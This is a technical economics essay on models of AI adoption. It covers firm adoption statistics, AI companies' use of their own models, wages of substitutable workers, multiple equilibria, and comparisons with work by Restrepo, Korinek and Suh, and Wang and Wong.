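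Estimates of AI adoption vary with what is counted. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, bases its index on payments to AI companies. By that measure, more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The article also notes that the index leaves out free tools and does not measure how intensively firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares adoption by about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who used generative AI for work.

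The share of firms using AI can be high while AI does little of the work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) measures intensity more directly by counting the business functions in which firms use AI. Of the American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. Adoption is 18% when firms are weighted equally and 32% when they are weighted by employment.

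Asking AI's customers better questions would bring such figures closer to Ef but would not measure Ea. An AI company that uses its own model doesn't pay another AI company for it, so an index of payments misses this use. In the Census survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses at a time, an AI company counts as a single yes whether AI does a tenth of its substitutable work or all of it.

National accounts can miss own use as well. Under an older edition of the European rules, reproduced in *Output (P.1)*, statisticians exclude from both output and inputs any goods and services that the same local unit of a business produces and uses up within the accounting period. This doesn't change GDP, but it makes the producer's recorded sales smaller. In the standard example with full own use at A = 3, AI companies sell AI worth 12.8% of GDP to final-goods firms, while their total output is worth 25.6%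 of GDP. An economist who used recorded sales as the Domar weight would predict that a 1% rise in A adds 0.13% to GDP, half the true effect.

K could be found from how much of their own output AI companies use and how much of their substitutable work that output does. It could also be inferred from the share of complementary workers that the AI sector employs. In the standard example, this share is 20% when K is 0.5, 28% at A = 3 and a third at the completion threshold, however much of its own output the sector uses. Inferring K from this share in a real economy would still require estimates of the production shares and a way to tell which workers AI cannot replace.

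## Output and wages after the completion threshold

Beyond the completion threshold, A** (3.46 in the standard example), the wage of substitutable workers depends on whether AI can also do the substitutable work inside AI companies. Their wage recovers if AI cannot do this work, but keeps falling as AI improves if it can.

### Why the jobs in AI companies matter

Without own use, substitutable workers no longer compete with AI beyond A**, so their wage can rise above its price. Dividing the cost equation by wS gives

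p/wS = (wC/wS)^c / (A × Phi)

The wage ratio on the right stays constant beyond A**, so p/wS equals A**/A. At A = 10 in the standard example, a substitutable worker earns 2.9 times the cost of having AI do the same work. An AI company would save money by replacing its staff with its own models, and only the assumed production function rules this out. The recovery therefore depends on AI being able to do a coder's work at a bank but not at an AI company, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code.

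When AI is used in its own production, AI companies replace substitutable workers, who then find jobs only if they cost no more than AI. The equality p = wS therefore still holds, and the wage ratio still follows (A × Phi)^(1/c). In the standard example, the ratio is 3 at A**, 25 at A = 10 and 100 at A = 20. Jackson and Kanik conclude that this economy has no finite completion threshold and that substitutable workers keep their jobs at an ever lower wage.

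### How large the AI sector becomes

The AI sector's Domar weight is K × aS, where K is total AI output relative to the final-goods sector's substitutable bundle. The earlier solution for K relied on p = wS, so with own use it still holds beyond A**. In the standard example,

K = 2 × (R − 1)/(R + 1), with R = (A/2)^2

K is 1 at A** and approaches 2 as A rises. For other production shares, K approaches 1/c, the number of units AI companies make for each unit they deliver when AI does all their substitutable work.

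The Domar weight therefore rises from aS towards aS/c, or from 1/3 towards 2/3 in the standard example. A 1% rise in A eventually adds almost 0.67% to GDP with own use, compared with 0.33% without it. The weight can exceed 1 because the AI sector's sales include the AI it uses itself, while GDP counts only final output. With s = 0.9 and aS = 1/3, the limit is 3.3. The limit is finite as long as complementary labour has some share in the cost of AI.

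Substitutable workers receive a share aS − c × E of GDP, where E is the Domar weight. This share goes to zero as E approaches aS/c, and GDP does not grow fast enough to keep their wage from falling. The final good must still cost 1, which in the standard example means that 27 × wS × wC × wF = 1. The complementary and final-goods-specific wages rise without limit, so the substitutable wage must fall towards zero. At high levels of A, each doubling of A cuts the substitutable wage by about 60%.

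Both GDP levels have simple formulas in the standard example. With own use, substitutable and complementary workers together earn two thirds of GDP in the ratio 1 to R. Combining this with the cost condition gives

GDP = [(R + 1)^2 / (4R)]^(1/3)

When AI is not used in its own production, the AI sector employs all substitutable workers and a third of complementary workers, and the production functions give GDP = (0.385 × A)^(1/3).

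| Standard example | A = 4, own use | A = 4, no own use | A = 10, own use | A = 10, no own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.160 | 1.155 | 1.891 | 1.567 |
| wS | 0.155 | 0.192 | 0.048 | 0.261 |
| wC | 0.619 | 0.577 | 1.212 | 0.784 |
| wF | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.630 | 0.522 |
| Price of AI | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| wC/wS | 4 | 3 | 25 | 3 |
| AI sector's Domar weight | 40.0% | 33.3% | 61.5% | 33.3% |

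Own use changes the distribution of income well before it adds much to output. At A = 4, it raises GDP by 0.5% but lowers the substitutable wage by 20%. At A = 10, it raises GDP by 21% and lowers that wage by 81%. Without own use, the substitutable wage returns to its pre-AI level at A = 20.8, where GDP is 2. With own use, the wage at that point is only 0.018, although GDP is 3.02.

A ban on own use would therefore protect substitutable workers at A = 10, whereas before A** it would only change who employs them. All three groups would earn more under a tax than under the ban. With own use, a 23.5% tax on complementary wages could bring the substitutable wage back to 0.333 and leave complementary workers with 0.927. Jackson and Kanik show that the tax rate needed to protect substitutable workers first rises and then falls as AI improves, provided the transition lasts long enough. It does with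 own use, and in the standard example the rate peaks at about 29%, near A = 4.7. After that, the complementary wage grows faster than the amount substitutable workers need.

Two of Jackson and Kanik's phrases about these economies are misleading. In a figure note, they write that the baseline "stagnates" beyond A**. Its Domar weight and wage ratio do stop rising, but its GDP still grows by aS percent for each 1% rise in A and is 36% higher at A = 10 than at A = 4. They also attribute the stronger growth under own use to AI's "self-improving nature", but nothing AI does in this model changes A, and GDP stays constant if A does. AI that improved itself would raise A, which is research feedback.

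### Adoption intensities beyond the threshold

Beyond A**, own use determines wages and output, but still not how much AI each sector uses. The two adoption intensities must satisfy Ef = K × (1 − s × Ea), as before. Since K is now greater than 1 and Ef cannot exceed 100%, AI companies must use some AI themselves.

At A = 4, K is 1.2, and AI does three units of substitutable work while people do one. AI companies could employ all, some or none of the substitutable workers, and wages and GDP would be the same. If they employ all of them, AI does a third of the substitutable work in the AI sector and all of it in final production. If they employ none, AI does 60% of the substitutable work in final production.

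| Standard example | Range of Ea | Range of Ef |
|---|---|---|
| A = 3.46 | 0–100% | 50–100% |
| A = 4 | 33–100% | 60–100% |
| A = 6 | 75–100% | 80–100% |
| A = 10 | 92–100% | 92–100% |

The ranges narrow because AI output grows while the number of workers does not. At A = 10, AI does 24 of the economy's 25 units of substitutable work, so moving all the workers from one sector to the other barely affects either.

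### When AI can replace the people who build it

With a Cobb-Douglas function, complementary labour always receives the same share of the cost of AI, and AI output is zero without it. That need not hold with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function that Jackson and Kanik use to check their results. With own use, this function becomes

AI output = A × [s × (substitutable labour + AI)^ρ + c × (complementary labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

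where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the substitutable bundle and complementary labour. The wage ratio during the transition is the one given earlier for a CES technology, and with own use it continues to apply beyond A**.

If σ is above 1, the ratio becomes infinite at a finite level of productivity:

A = s^(−σ/(σ − 1))

For σ = 2 and s = 1/2 this is A = 4, and the wage ratio simplifies to A/(4 − A). The ratio is 3 at A = 3, 39 at A = 3.9 and 399 at A = 3.99.

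A direct calculation explains why 4 is the limit. Suppose an AI company employs nobody and uses only X units of AI. Its output is then

A × [s × X^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A × s^(σ/(σ − 1)) × X

which is A × X/4 in this example. At A = 3, a unit of AI makes 0.75 units, so the company could not even replace the AI it uses up. At A = 4, a unit makes exactly one unit, and AI reproduces itself one for one without any human labour.

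As A approaches 4, AI becomes so plentiful that GDP grows without limit. With the rest of the standard example unchanged, GDP is 1.10 at A = 3, 2.17 at A = 3.9 and 4.65 at A = 3.99, while the substitutable wage falls from 0.183 to 0.036 and then 0.008. At A = 5, a company could turn one unit of AI into 1.25 units and make a profit at any positive price, so no competitive equilibrium with a positive price exists.

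Unlimited GDP in the model does not mean that a real economy would produce infinite output, because the model leaves out chips, electricity and the time that production takes. The self-replication condition is separate and concerns machines that build machines over time. Unlimited GDP also requires that final-goods firms can keep replacing other inputs with AI. If the elasticity of substitution in final production were below 1, the fixed supply of nurses, teachers and similar workers would limit GDP even if AI were free.

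Jackson and Kanik describe the point where the wage ratio becomes infinite as the analogue of the completion threshold. This comparison holds only if AI is used to produce AI. Otherwise, when σ is 2, AI takes over all substitutable work in final production at A = 8/3, and the wage ratio then stays at 2 however high A rises.

If σ is below 1, the amount of complementary labour limits how much AI can be made, however much of the other input is used. With σ = 0.5 and c = 1/2, each complementary worker in the AI sector can make at most 2 × A units of AI, even with unlimited AI as an input. The wage gap widens more slowly, so at A = 10 the wage ratio is 12.1 instead of 25, and the substitutable wage is 0.078 instead of 0.048. The substitutable wage still falls towards zero as A rises, but the Domar weight returns to aS in the long run instead of approaching aS/c, because complementary labour becomes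 almost the whole cost of AI.

| Standard example with own use | wC/wS at A = 3 | wC/wS at A = 3.9 | GDP at A = 3.9 | wS at A = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.114 | 0.176 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.149 | 0.159 |
| σ = 2 | 3.0 | 39.0 | 2.173 | 0.036 |

The three economies are still fairly similar at A = 3, so it would be hard to distinguish them using early wage data. Forecasts for higher levels of A therefore depend heavily on estimates of the elasticity.

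### If workers can change occupation

Substitutable workers do badly partly because the model does not let them become another type of worker. In the standard example with own use at A = 10, they earn 0.048. If all of them became complementary workers, everyone in the economy would earn 0.975, almost three times the wage before AI. If they all became final-goods-specific workers instead, for example by training as nurses or teachers, each would earn 0.387, which is 16% more than before AI. This is much less than the 0.630 that final-goods-specific workers earn without the switch, because there would be twice as many of them.

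Retraining only some substitutable workers does not raise wages for the rest. If a tenth of them become complementary workers, GDP rises by 6%, but the substitutable wage falls from 0.048 to 0.047. When AI is used in its own production, the transition never ends, so even large-scale retraining leaves the wage ratio at 25 as long as anyone remains in substitutable work.

The low wage is thus a prediction about people who cannot change occupation. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) when they let workers differ in skill. In their model, a shrinking fraction of "superstar" workers earns rising wages, while automation sharply reduces the value of most other people's labour. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task a human can.

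### If people have other tasks to do

New kinds of work, which Jackson and Kanik's model leaves out, could employ displaced workers even without formal retraining, but this depends on what tasks the work involves. Korinek and Suh argue that a new occupation usually recombines elementary tasks that people already performed. A prompt engineer, for instance, decides what output is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. If AI can do each of these tasks, it can do the new job too.

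New jobs therefore support wages only if they contain something that AI cannot yet do. In Korinek and Suh's main model, workers can move to any task, and automation proceeds from simple tasks to complex ones. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, there are always some left for workers. Wages can then rise forever if investment in machines keeps pace with automation. With the parameter values in their simulations, wages keep growing if automation removes less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate, labour is no longer scarce and wages collapse.

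A wage collapse need not be permanent. In one simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to grow again around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) also allows the number of products to change and, according to its subtitle, job losses "show up before job creation". New tasks could therefore reverse the fall in wages but arrive too late for many workers who lose their jobs.

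### If compute or energy is scarce

AI also needs computing power, or compute, which Jackson and Kanik's production function omits. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can do all work but needs compute for every task. A worker who does a task saves the compute AI would have used, and competition sets the wage at the value of that compute. Wages therefore settle above zero, and they are higher for work that would take AI more compute.

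Scarcity alone does not produce this result. In Restrepo's economy, compute eventually does all the work that growth requires, so doubling it roughly doubles output and an extra unit keeps its value. In Jackson and Kanik's economy, AI must always be combined with labour it cannot replace, so each extra unit of AI adds less than the one before. At A = 10, the final-goods sector's substitutable bundle has grown from 1 unit to 13, while GDP has less than doubled. If AI companies needed a constant stock of chips but kept getting more AI from each one, the substitutable wage would still fall towards zero. The chips would prevent this only if they capped the amount of AI. Holding the bundle at 2.5 units, its size at A = 4, would keep the wage between about 0.15 and 0.18.

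Restrepo also shows that total wages never drop below their pre-AGI level if compute and labour are the only scarce resources. A representative group of workers could always set up an economy without AI and produce what they did before, so the AI economy must pay them at least as much. This is consistent with Jackson and Kanik's model, where total wages equal GDP and rise with it. Restrepo's result does not guarantee the wages of substitutable workers as a group, since they could not produce the old output without complementary and final-goods-specific labour. In Restrepo's model, wages for a particular skill can fall during the transition. They fall gradually when a shortage of compute delays automation, and may drop suddenly when a new algorithm makes a task cheap to automate.

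Physical work may be the best example of tasks that people keep doing because automating them takes too much compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model by assuming that perception, movement and handling objects often take far more computing than mathematics or logic. People can then keep doing essential physical tasks for a long time, and indefinitely if the supply of compute has an upper limit. In that case labour keeps a positive share of GDP. Displaced coders benefit only if they can take physical jobs.

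A shortage of energy or minerals can lower wages, because all production needs them, including human work. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of the value of output to their slowest scenario. In that scenario, automation removes 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages would otherwise rise forever. The fixed resource lowers the return on building more machines, so automation eventually outpaces investment. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee for total wages fails in such an economy, since workers who left the AI economy would still have to compete with it for land and energy. He expects any loss to be limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of both.

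## Why wages and prices are unique when adoption is not

At each level of AI productivity, Jackson and Kanik's economy has one set of wages and prices but many possible adoption intensities. This is because, under certain conditions, any competitive economy produces as much as its resources allow. That maximum is unique, but there may be many ways to produce it.

### Why a competitive economy produces the most it can

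The argument requires that production has constant returns to scale, that every input and product has a market in which firms take the price as given, and that the supply of each kind of labour is fixed. It also requires a single final good, so that "the most" has a clear meaning.

In equilibrium, every firm makes zero profit, and no firm could make a positive profit at the equilibrium prices by producing in another way. If all firms switched to another plan that the available workers could carry out, their combined profits at those prices would equal final output minus wages, because sales of AI by some firms cancel against purchases by others. Since no firm can make a profit, final output under the new plan cannot exceed total wages. Total wages equal final output in the original equilibrium, so the new plan cannot produce more.

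Jackson and Kanik use this property to show that a monopoly over AI lowers GDP. The monopolist produces less AI than a competitive economy would. The monopolist's plan is also feasible under competition, but the competitive plan yields more final output.

The argument can fail if any one of its conditions fails. With increasing returns, a large AI sector would have lower unit costs than a small one, so a small sector might stay small. With several final goods, a change in who earns the income could change what people buy, and therefore prices. With externalities or search frictions, some effects or opportunities have no market. *Strategic formation of production networks* (2024) drops the condition that firms take prices as given. It notes that firms which choose suppliers to minimise costs act in line with consumers' interests. In its model, firms instead choose suppliers to raise their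 profits, anticipating how the rest of the economy will respond, so output may be below its maximum.

### How the maximum determines wages

The same reasoning links each wage to the largest possible output. Adding one worker of a given type raises that output by at most the wage, and removing one lowers it by at least the wage. If output changes smoothly with the number of workers, a small addition and a small reduction have the same effect per worker, so only one wage is possible. If output has a kink at the current number of workers, the two effects differ, and any wage between them is possible.

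Jackson and Kanik's economy has no kinks because it uses Cobb-Douglas functions. In the standard example at A = 3, a complementary worker in the AI sector uses 2.25 units of substitutable work and makes 4.5 units of AI. The net gain is 2.25 units, as much as 2.25 substitutable workers could contribute, so the complementary wage is 2.25 times the substitutable wage.

Let N be the number of complementary workers in the AI sector. The final-goods sector then has 1 + 2.25 × N units of substitutable work and 1 − N complementary workers, so

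GDP = [(1 + 2.25 × N) × (1 − N)]^(1/3)

GDP reaches its maximum of 1.055 at N = 0.278. Any other division of complementary workers would produce less, so the maximum determines the size of both sectors. However, the formula includes only the total amount of substitutable work. GDP is therefore the same whether people or AI do that work in a particular sector, which gives the line of equilibria described earlier.

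All these allocations also have the same wages. At the equilibrium prices, the firms' combined profit is zero under any plan that reaches the maximum, and no firm can make a profit. Every firm therefore breaks even and is willing to carry out its part of the plan.

### A small example with many best plans

A linear programme is a maximisation problem in which inputs and outputs change in proportion. Suppose one routine task and one hour of complementary labour produce one unit of the final good or, in the AI sector, three units of AI. An hour of substitutable labour or a unit of AI can do one routine task. The economy has 10 hours of substitutable and 40 hours of complementary labour.

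If the AI sector uses N hours of complementary labour, 40 − N hours remain for final production. Final production also has 10 + 2N tasks available, because each hour in the AI sector yields three tasks and uses up one. Final output cannot exceed either amount, so it is highest at N = 10, which gives 30 units of the final good.

The economy then has 40 tasks, 30 in final production and 10 in the AI sector. AI does 30 of them and people do 10. The people could all work in the AI sector, all work in final production, or be split between the two, and output is 30 in every case.

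The shadow price of a resource is the extra output that one more unit of it makes possible. With S hours of substitutable labour and C hours of complementary labour, the largest output is (S + 2C)/3 if C is greater than S. An extra hour of substitutable labour therefore adds 1/3 to output and one of complementary labour adds 2/3, whichever plan the economy follows. At these wages, total pay is 30, which equals final output.

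With 40 hours of each kind of labour, the economy makes no AI and produces 40 units. Losing an hour of substitutable labour would reduce output by 1/3 of a unit, but gaining one would add nothing, because no complementary labour would be left to go with it. Any substitutable wage between 0 and 1/3 is therefore consistent with equilibrium, even though only one plan is best. Jackson and Kanik's functions rule out this kink in output.

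### Prices that do not depend on demand

Wassily Leontief's input-output models describe industries that use one another's products in constant proportions. In 1949, Paul Samuelson and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen independently proved that firms may keep to constant proportions even when they are free to change them, a result published in 1951 and known as the non-substitution theorem. Akhabbar (2013), in *Samuelson and the Non-Substitution Theorem*, lists its main conditions. Returns to scale are constant, each process makes only one product (unlike deer hunting, which yields both venison and skins), and the economy has only one primary factor, meaning an input it cannot produce.

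Wolfowitz (1952), in a review of *Activity Analysis of Production and Allocation*, states the theorem as a maximisation problem. An economy with a given amount of labour must deliver given amounts of every good but one and as much as possible of the last. The best input proportions in each industry are the same whatever those given amounts are. In Samuelson's words, "all desirable substitutions have already been made by the competitive market". If labour is the only primary factor, every cost is ultimately a labour cost, so the technique that needs the least labour is cheapest whatever people buy.

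Jackson and Kanik's economy has three primary factors, one for each kind of labour, so the theorem does not cover it. Relative wages can change with demand and labour supply, and the cheapest technique can change with them. *The Non-Substitution Theorem* (Kuga, 2001) shows that part of the result still holds. For any given set of wages, only one set of product prices equals costs, even if an industry uses its own product. Kuga assumes smooth cost functions, but a direct calculation gives the same answer for AI. At A = 3 and a complementary wage of 0.487, AI companies that rely fully on own use break even only at a price of 0.487/2.25, or 0.216.

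During the transition, the economy fits the theorem more closely than its three factors suggest. One complementary worker can replace 2.25 substitutable workers by making AI, so the two groups act like a single primary factor of size LS + 2.25 × LC. Technology alone then sets their relative wage, and retraining therefore does not change it. Final-goods-specific labour remains a separate factor, and its relative wage still depends on the number of such workers.

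### When a sector uses its own product

It makes sense for the AI sector to use its own output only if it makes more AI than it uses up. This is the simplest case of the Hawkins-Simon condition, which an input-output model must meet to be able to produce any combination of final goods. In the linear programme, the AI sector uses one task to make three units of AI, so it meets the condition. If the same inputs made only one unit, the sector would have no AI left to sell.

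*On the Productivity Criteria of Leontief Matrices* (Zalai, 1983) extends the idea to groups of industries. A group engages in "self-serving production" if it uses up at least as much of its own products as it makes. If all goods need some primary factor with a positive price, at least one industry in such a group makes a loss, so a competitive economy would not sustain this production.

With a Cobb-Douglas function, AI companies that rely fully on own use consume s units of AI for each unit they make. They meet the condition at every level of A, as long as complementary labour makes up some share of costs. In the CES economy with an elasticity of 2, they meet it only below the limit of A = 4 calculated earlier.

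*Endogenous Production Networks* (Acemoglu and Azar, 2020) studies a wider choice of inputs. Firms make each product from labour and a set of other products they select, and each possible set has its own productivity. The model has a unique equilibrium. For the Cobb-Douglas case, Acemoglu and Azar show that prices have a single solution because every industry needs labour, which keeps the combined cost share of its other inputs below 1. Two sets of inputs would cost the same in such a model only by coincidence, whereas in Jackson and Kanik's economy the equality lasts throughout the transition.

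### Why the tie between people and AI lasts

In economics, a switch point is a point at which two techniques cost the same. Firms can then use either technique, or both in any proportion, but a small change in prices usually makes one cheaper than the other. An AI company can do its substitutable work with people or with its own models. The two continue to cost the same at every level of A above the onset, because the substitutable wage falls along with the price of AI.

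Trade theory has a similar indeterminacy when a country can make more kinds of goods than it has factors of production. Melvin (1968), in *Production and Trade with Two Factors and Three Goods*, examined the simplest case. As an illustration, suppose that a unit of wheat takes 1 hour of labour and 3 units of land, a unit of cloth takes 3 hours and 1 unit of land, and a unit of furniture takes 2 of each. A unit of each good sells for 4 on world markets. A country with 40 hours of labour and 40 units of land can make 10 units of wheat and 10 of cloth, or 20 of furniture, or a mixture. In every case, its income is 80, and an hour of labour and a unit of land each earn 1.

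*The geometry of global production and factor price equalisation* (Ekeland and Guesnerie, 2010) gives the general rule. In an economy with L goods and K factors, where L is at least K, the efficient combinations of goods form flat pieces with L − K dimensions. With three goods and two factors, these are line segments like the one between furniture and the wheat-cloth mixture.

The many equilibria in Jackson and Kanik's economy come from perfect substitution, not from the number of goods, since the economy has only two products and three factors. In the trade example, the country might export furniture or import it, but here each sector produces the same amount in every equilibrium, and only the division of people and AI between the sectors can vary.

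### If AI replaces workers at slightly different rates

AI and workers can tie on cost in both sectors only if AI replaces workers at the same rate in each. Suppose a unit of AI still replaces one worker in final production but replaces 1.01 workers in AI production. A unit of AI costs the same as a worker but gets slightly more done at AI companies, so these companies use only AI. If a unit of AI replaces 0.99 workers there, they employ only people.

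The table shows the standard example at A = 3.

| Workers replaced by one unit of AI in AI production | Adoption in the AI sector (Ea) | Adoption in final goods (Ef) | wS | wC | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 76.9% | 0.216 | 0.487 | 1.055 |
| 0.99 | 0% | 76.9% | 0.216 | 0.487 | 1.055 |
| 1.00 | 0–100% | 38.5–76.9% | 0.216 | 0.487 | 1.055 |
| 1.01 | 100% | 38.9% | 0.215 | 0.489 | 1.056 |
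| 1.10 | 100% | 42.4% | 0.205 | 0.507 | 1.068 |

When the rate goes from 0.99 to 1.01, adoption in the AI sector jumps from 0 to 100% and adoption in final production falls by about half, but the substitutable wage falls by only 0.6%. Larger differences affect wages more. At a rate of 1.1, AI companies gain a significant cost advantage from their own models, and the substitutable wage is about 5% lower.

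A rate above 1 also lowers the value of A at which AI becomes worth producing. At a rate of 1.01, this onset falls from 2 to 1.99. Using AI to produce AI therefore leaves the onset unchanged only if a unit of AI replaces no more workers in AI production than in final production.

Adoption costs single out one allocation of AI across sectors only if they differ between sectors or depend on how much AI a sector already uses. If every user has to spend 5% of the price of AI on checking its work, AI becomes less attractive everywhere and many allocations remain possible. If only banks bear this cost, AI companies use as much of their own AI as they can. If instead the easiest tasks cost little to hand over and later ones cost slightly more, each sector adopts AI until the next task is no longer worth handing over. If these costs are small and follow the same pattern in both sectors, both reach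 the same adoption intensity, as in Jackson and Kanik's plots.

Imperfect substitution has a similar effect. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between AI and substitutable labour is 20 rather than infinite in both sectors. Both sectors then combine the two in the same proportion, which depends on their relative price. For firms to use 1.25 units of AI for each unit of labour, as the standard economy does at A = 3, the wage has to be 1.25^(1/20) times the price of AI, or about 1.1% higher. Retraining could then change the wage gap, but only slightly, because a small change in relative prices shifts demand a lot.

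Adoption is therefore unlikely to be exactly indeterminate in a real economy. But as long as AI and people are close substitutes, small differences in cost can still change adoption a lot while hardly changing wages.

### If people can work less

The premise of constant labour supply matters more for GDP. In online discussions of AI, some writers argue that better automation can lower GDP even in a competitive economy. They reason that automation lowers wages, people respond by working less, and the lost work can outweigh the gain in productivity.

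A simple model illustrates this. An economy has one unit of capital, which can be used with labour or alone. When capital is used with labour, output is the square root of capital times labour. When it is used alone, each unit of capital produces B units of output, where B is the productivity of automation. People supply 1 − 1/W units of labour at a wage of W, and none if the wage is 1 or less.

Without automation, people supply 0.172 units of labour at a wage of 1.207, and GDP is 0.414. Capital earns 0.207, so its owners begin to automate when B exceeds that amount. As they do, people have less capital to work with, and wages and hours fall. At B = 0.25, nobody works and GDP has fallen 40% to 0.25. GDP then rises with B, but returns to its original level only at B = 0.414.

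How far GDP falls depends heavily on the parameter values. If people initially work half their maximum hours, GDP falls by at most 9%. If they work the same hours at any wage, it does not fall. In the first example, keeping labour at 0.172 would give a GDP of 0.422 at B = 0.25, slightly more than before automation.

GDP therefore falls because people work less, which does not contradict the output-maximisation argument, since that argument holds labour constant. When people can choose their hours, a competitive economy maximises output minus the value of the time they give up. The labour supply curve measures this value because it shows the lowest wage at which people would work each additional hour. Before automation, the time people gave up was worth 0.188, leaving a net benefit of 0.226. At B = 0.25 they give up no time, so the net benefit is 0.25, which is 11% higher than before automation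 even though GDP is 40% lower.

That total includes a transfer from workers, who lose 0.019, to capital owners, who gain 0.043. A fall in GDP can also reduce tax revenue just when displaced workers need support, because governments tax income and not free time. If people stop working because a minimum wage prevents firms from hiring them, the labour market no longer meets the conditions of the argument, and their lost output is a real loss.

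Wages can still be unique when hours vary. If each group's hours rise with its own wage and depend on nothing else, output minus the value of time has a single maximum, which determines wages as before. A gain in GDP is less certain, particularly near the onset of AI. At A = 2.1 in the standard example, the substitutable wage falls by 5% and GDP rises by only 0.08%. If substitutable workers reduce their hours by 0.1% for each 1% fall in their wage and nobody else changes theirs, the lost work lowers GDP by about 0.15%, which turns the gain into a loss.

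## Models in which the economy itself has several equilibria

The argument that wages are unique takes the productivity of each technology as given. If productivity instead depends on what the whole economy does, and firms ignore their own effect on it, the same workers and know-how may support more than one level of wages and output.

### When AI improves with use

Suppose that in the standard example AI productivity, A, is 1.8 when total AI output is below 1 and 3 when it is 1 or more, perhaps because AI companies learn from one another's experience. Each company is too small to affect the total, so it treats A as given.

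The economy is in equilibrium both when A is 1.8 and when A is 3. If nobody makes AI, A is 1.8 and a unit of AI costs about 0.370. That is 11% more than the wage of the worker it could replace, so no company has a reason to start making it. If A is 3, AI companies make 1.25 units, which is enough to keep A at 3.

| | No-AI economy | AI economy |
|---|---|---|
| AI productivity (A) | 1.8 | 3 |
| Total AI output | 0 | 1.25 |
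| GDP | 1.000 | 1.055 |
| wS | 0.333 | 0.216 |
| wC | 0.333 | 0.487 |
| wF | 0.333 | 0.352 |

Substitutable workers prefer the economy without AI, where they earn about 50% more. Complementary workers gain 46% from AI and final-goods-specific workers gain 5.5%, so both prefer the AI economy. If complementary workers transferred enough of their gain to substitutable workers, all three groups would prefer the AI economy.

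The no-AI economy produces less than it could, even though every firm maximises its profit. A company that starts making AI helps raise productivity at every other AI company, but nobody pays it for this benefit, which economists call an externality.

A change in expectations could be enough to move the economy. If all AI companies expected A to be 3, they would hire enough people to make 1.25 units of AI, and A would rise to 3. A government could also subsidise AI until AI output reaches 1. At A = 1.8, the subsidy would have to cover about 36% of the cost of AI. GDP would drop to about 0.90 in the meantime, because the economy would be making a lot of AI with poor technology. Once A had risen to 3, the subsidy could end, and the higher GDP would make up for a year of losses in a little under two years.

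The economy could also move the other way. A 7% tax on AI would reduce output at A = 3 to just below 1. Productivity would fall back to 1.8 and the AI sector would close. Abolishing the tax would not reopen the sector, so a temporary policy could have a permanent effect.

A third equilibrium can exist if productivity rises more gradually with use. For example, if productivity, A, rises linearly from 1.8 to 3 as AI output goes from 0 to 1, there is also an equilibrium with an AI output of 0.62 and a productivity of 2.55. This equilibrium is unstable, because slightly more AI would raise productivity enough to make still more AI worth producing, and slightly less would start a decline in AI output.

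The AI economy also still has many possible adoption intensities, since AI companies may use anything from none to half of their own output. The division of AI between sectors affects wages if productivity depends on how much AI the final-goods firms buy, but not if it depends on total AI output. In the first case, final-goods firms must buy at least 1 unit to keep productivity from falling, so AI companies can keep no more than 0.25 of their 1.25 units.

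### When AI learns from the workers it may replace

In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2025) study an economy where AI learns from people at work. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as NBER working paper 33867, and a version dated August 2025 is Richmond Fed working paper 26-01.

In this economy, people without a job need time to find one. Once they do, AI makes them more productive, and AI improves by learning from them. Its capability also decays as errors appear:

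growth rate of AI capability = µ × H − δ

Here H is the share of people with a job, µ is the rate at which AI learns from them, and δ is the rate at which AI decays.

A firm occasionally gets the chance to replace a worker with AI, and this happens more often as AI improves. The firm first uses the threat of replacement to renegotiate the worker's pay. If the job is worth more to the firm and the worker together than replacement is worth to the firm, they agree on lower pay and the worker stays. Otherwise the firm replaces the worker with AI, and the worker becomes unemployed.

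The economy can end up in one of three long-run states:

- *No AI.* AI decays faster than it learns, even at normal employment. Its capability falls towards zero and the labour market works as it did before.
- *Some AI.* Firms replace workers whenever they get the chance. AI improves until so few people have jobs that learning only just makes up for decay. At that point µ × H = δ, so employment settles at δ/µ.
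- *Unbounded AI.* Firms keep their workers after renegotiating pay. Employment stays high, AI keeps learning, and productivity grows without limit.

In the some-AI state, AI that learns faster leaves fewer people employed, because it takes fewer people to maintain its capability. Those who still have jobs are more productive and earn more.

### What the calibration predicts

Wang and Wong find that, with parameter values meant to represent the United States, the economy moves to the some-AI state, the only possible long-run outcome. They set µ at 0.632 and δ at 0.462, so employment falls by 23%, from 95% of people to about 73%, and unemployment rises from 5% to about 27%. About half of the fall in employment, 11.5 percentage points, occurs in the first five years.

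In both versions of Wang and Wong's paper, productivity ends up 366% above its level when AI arrives, or about 4.7 times as high, although the May abstract describes the gain as "more than threefold" and the August abstract as threefold. The transition differs between the versions. When firms can respond to AI by creating more vacancies, employment falls faster in the May version but more slowly in the August version.

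These numbers are illustrative at best. Long-run employment depends only on δ/µ, and the evidence for both parameters is weak. Wang and Wong base µ on the "learning rate" used in machine learning, which they set at 0.001 per hour, from a range of 0.0001 to 0.01. But that rate controls how far a model's parameters move in each training step and does not measure how much AI learns from an employee. At the bottom of the range for µ, AI would never take off, and at the top, δ/µ would put employment at about 7%. Wang and Wong base δ on Moore's law, assuming that an AI system loses half its capability in 18 months.

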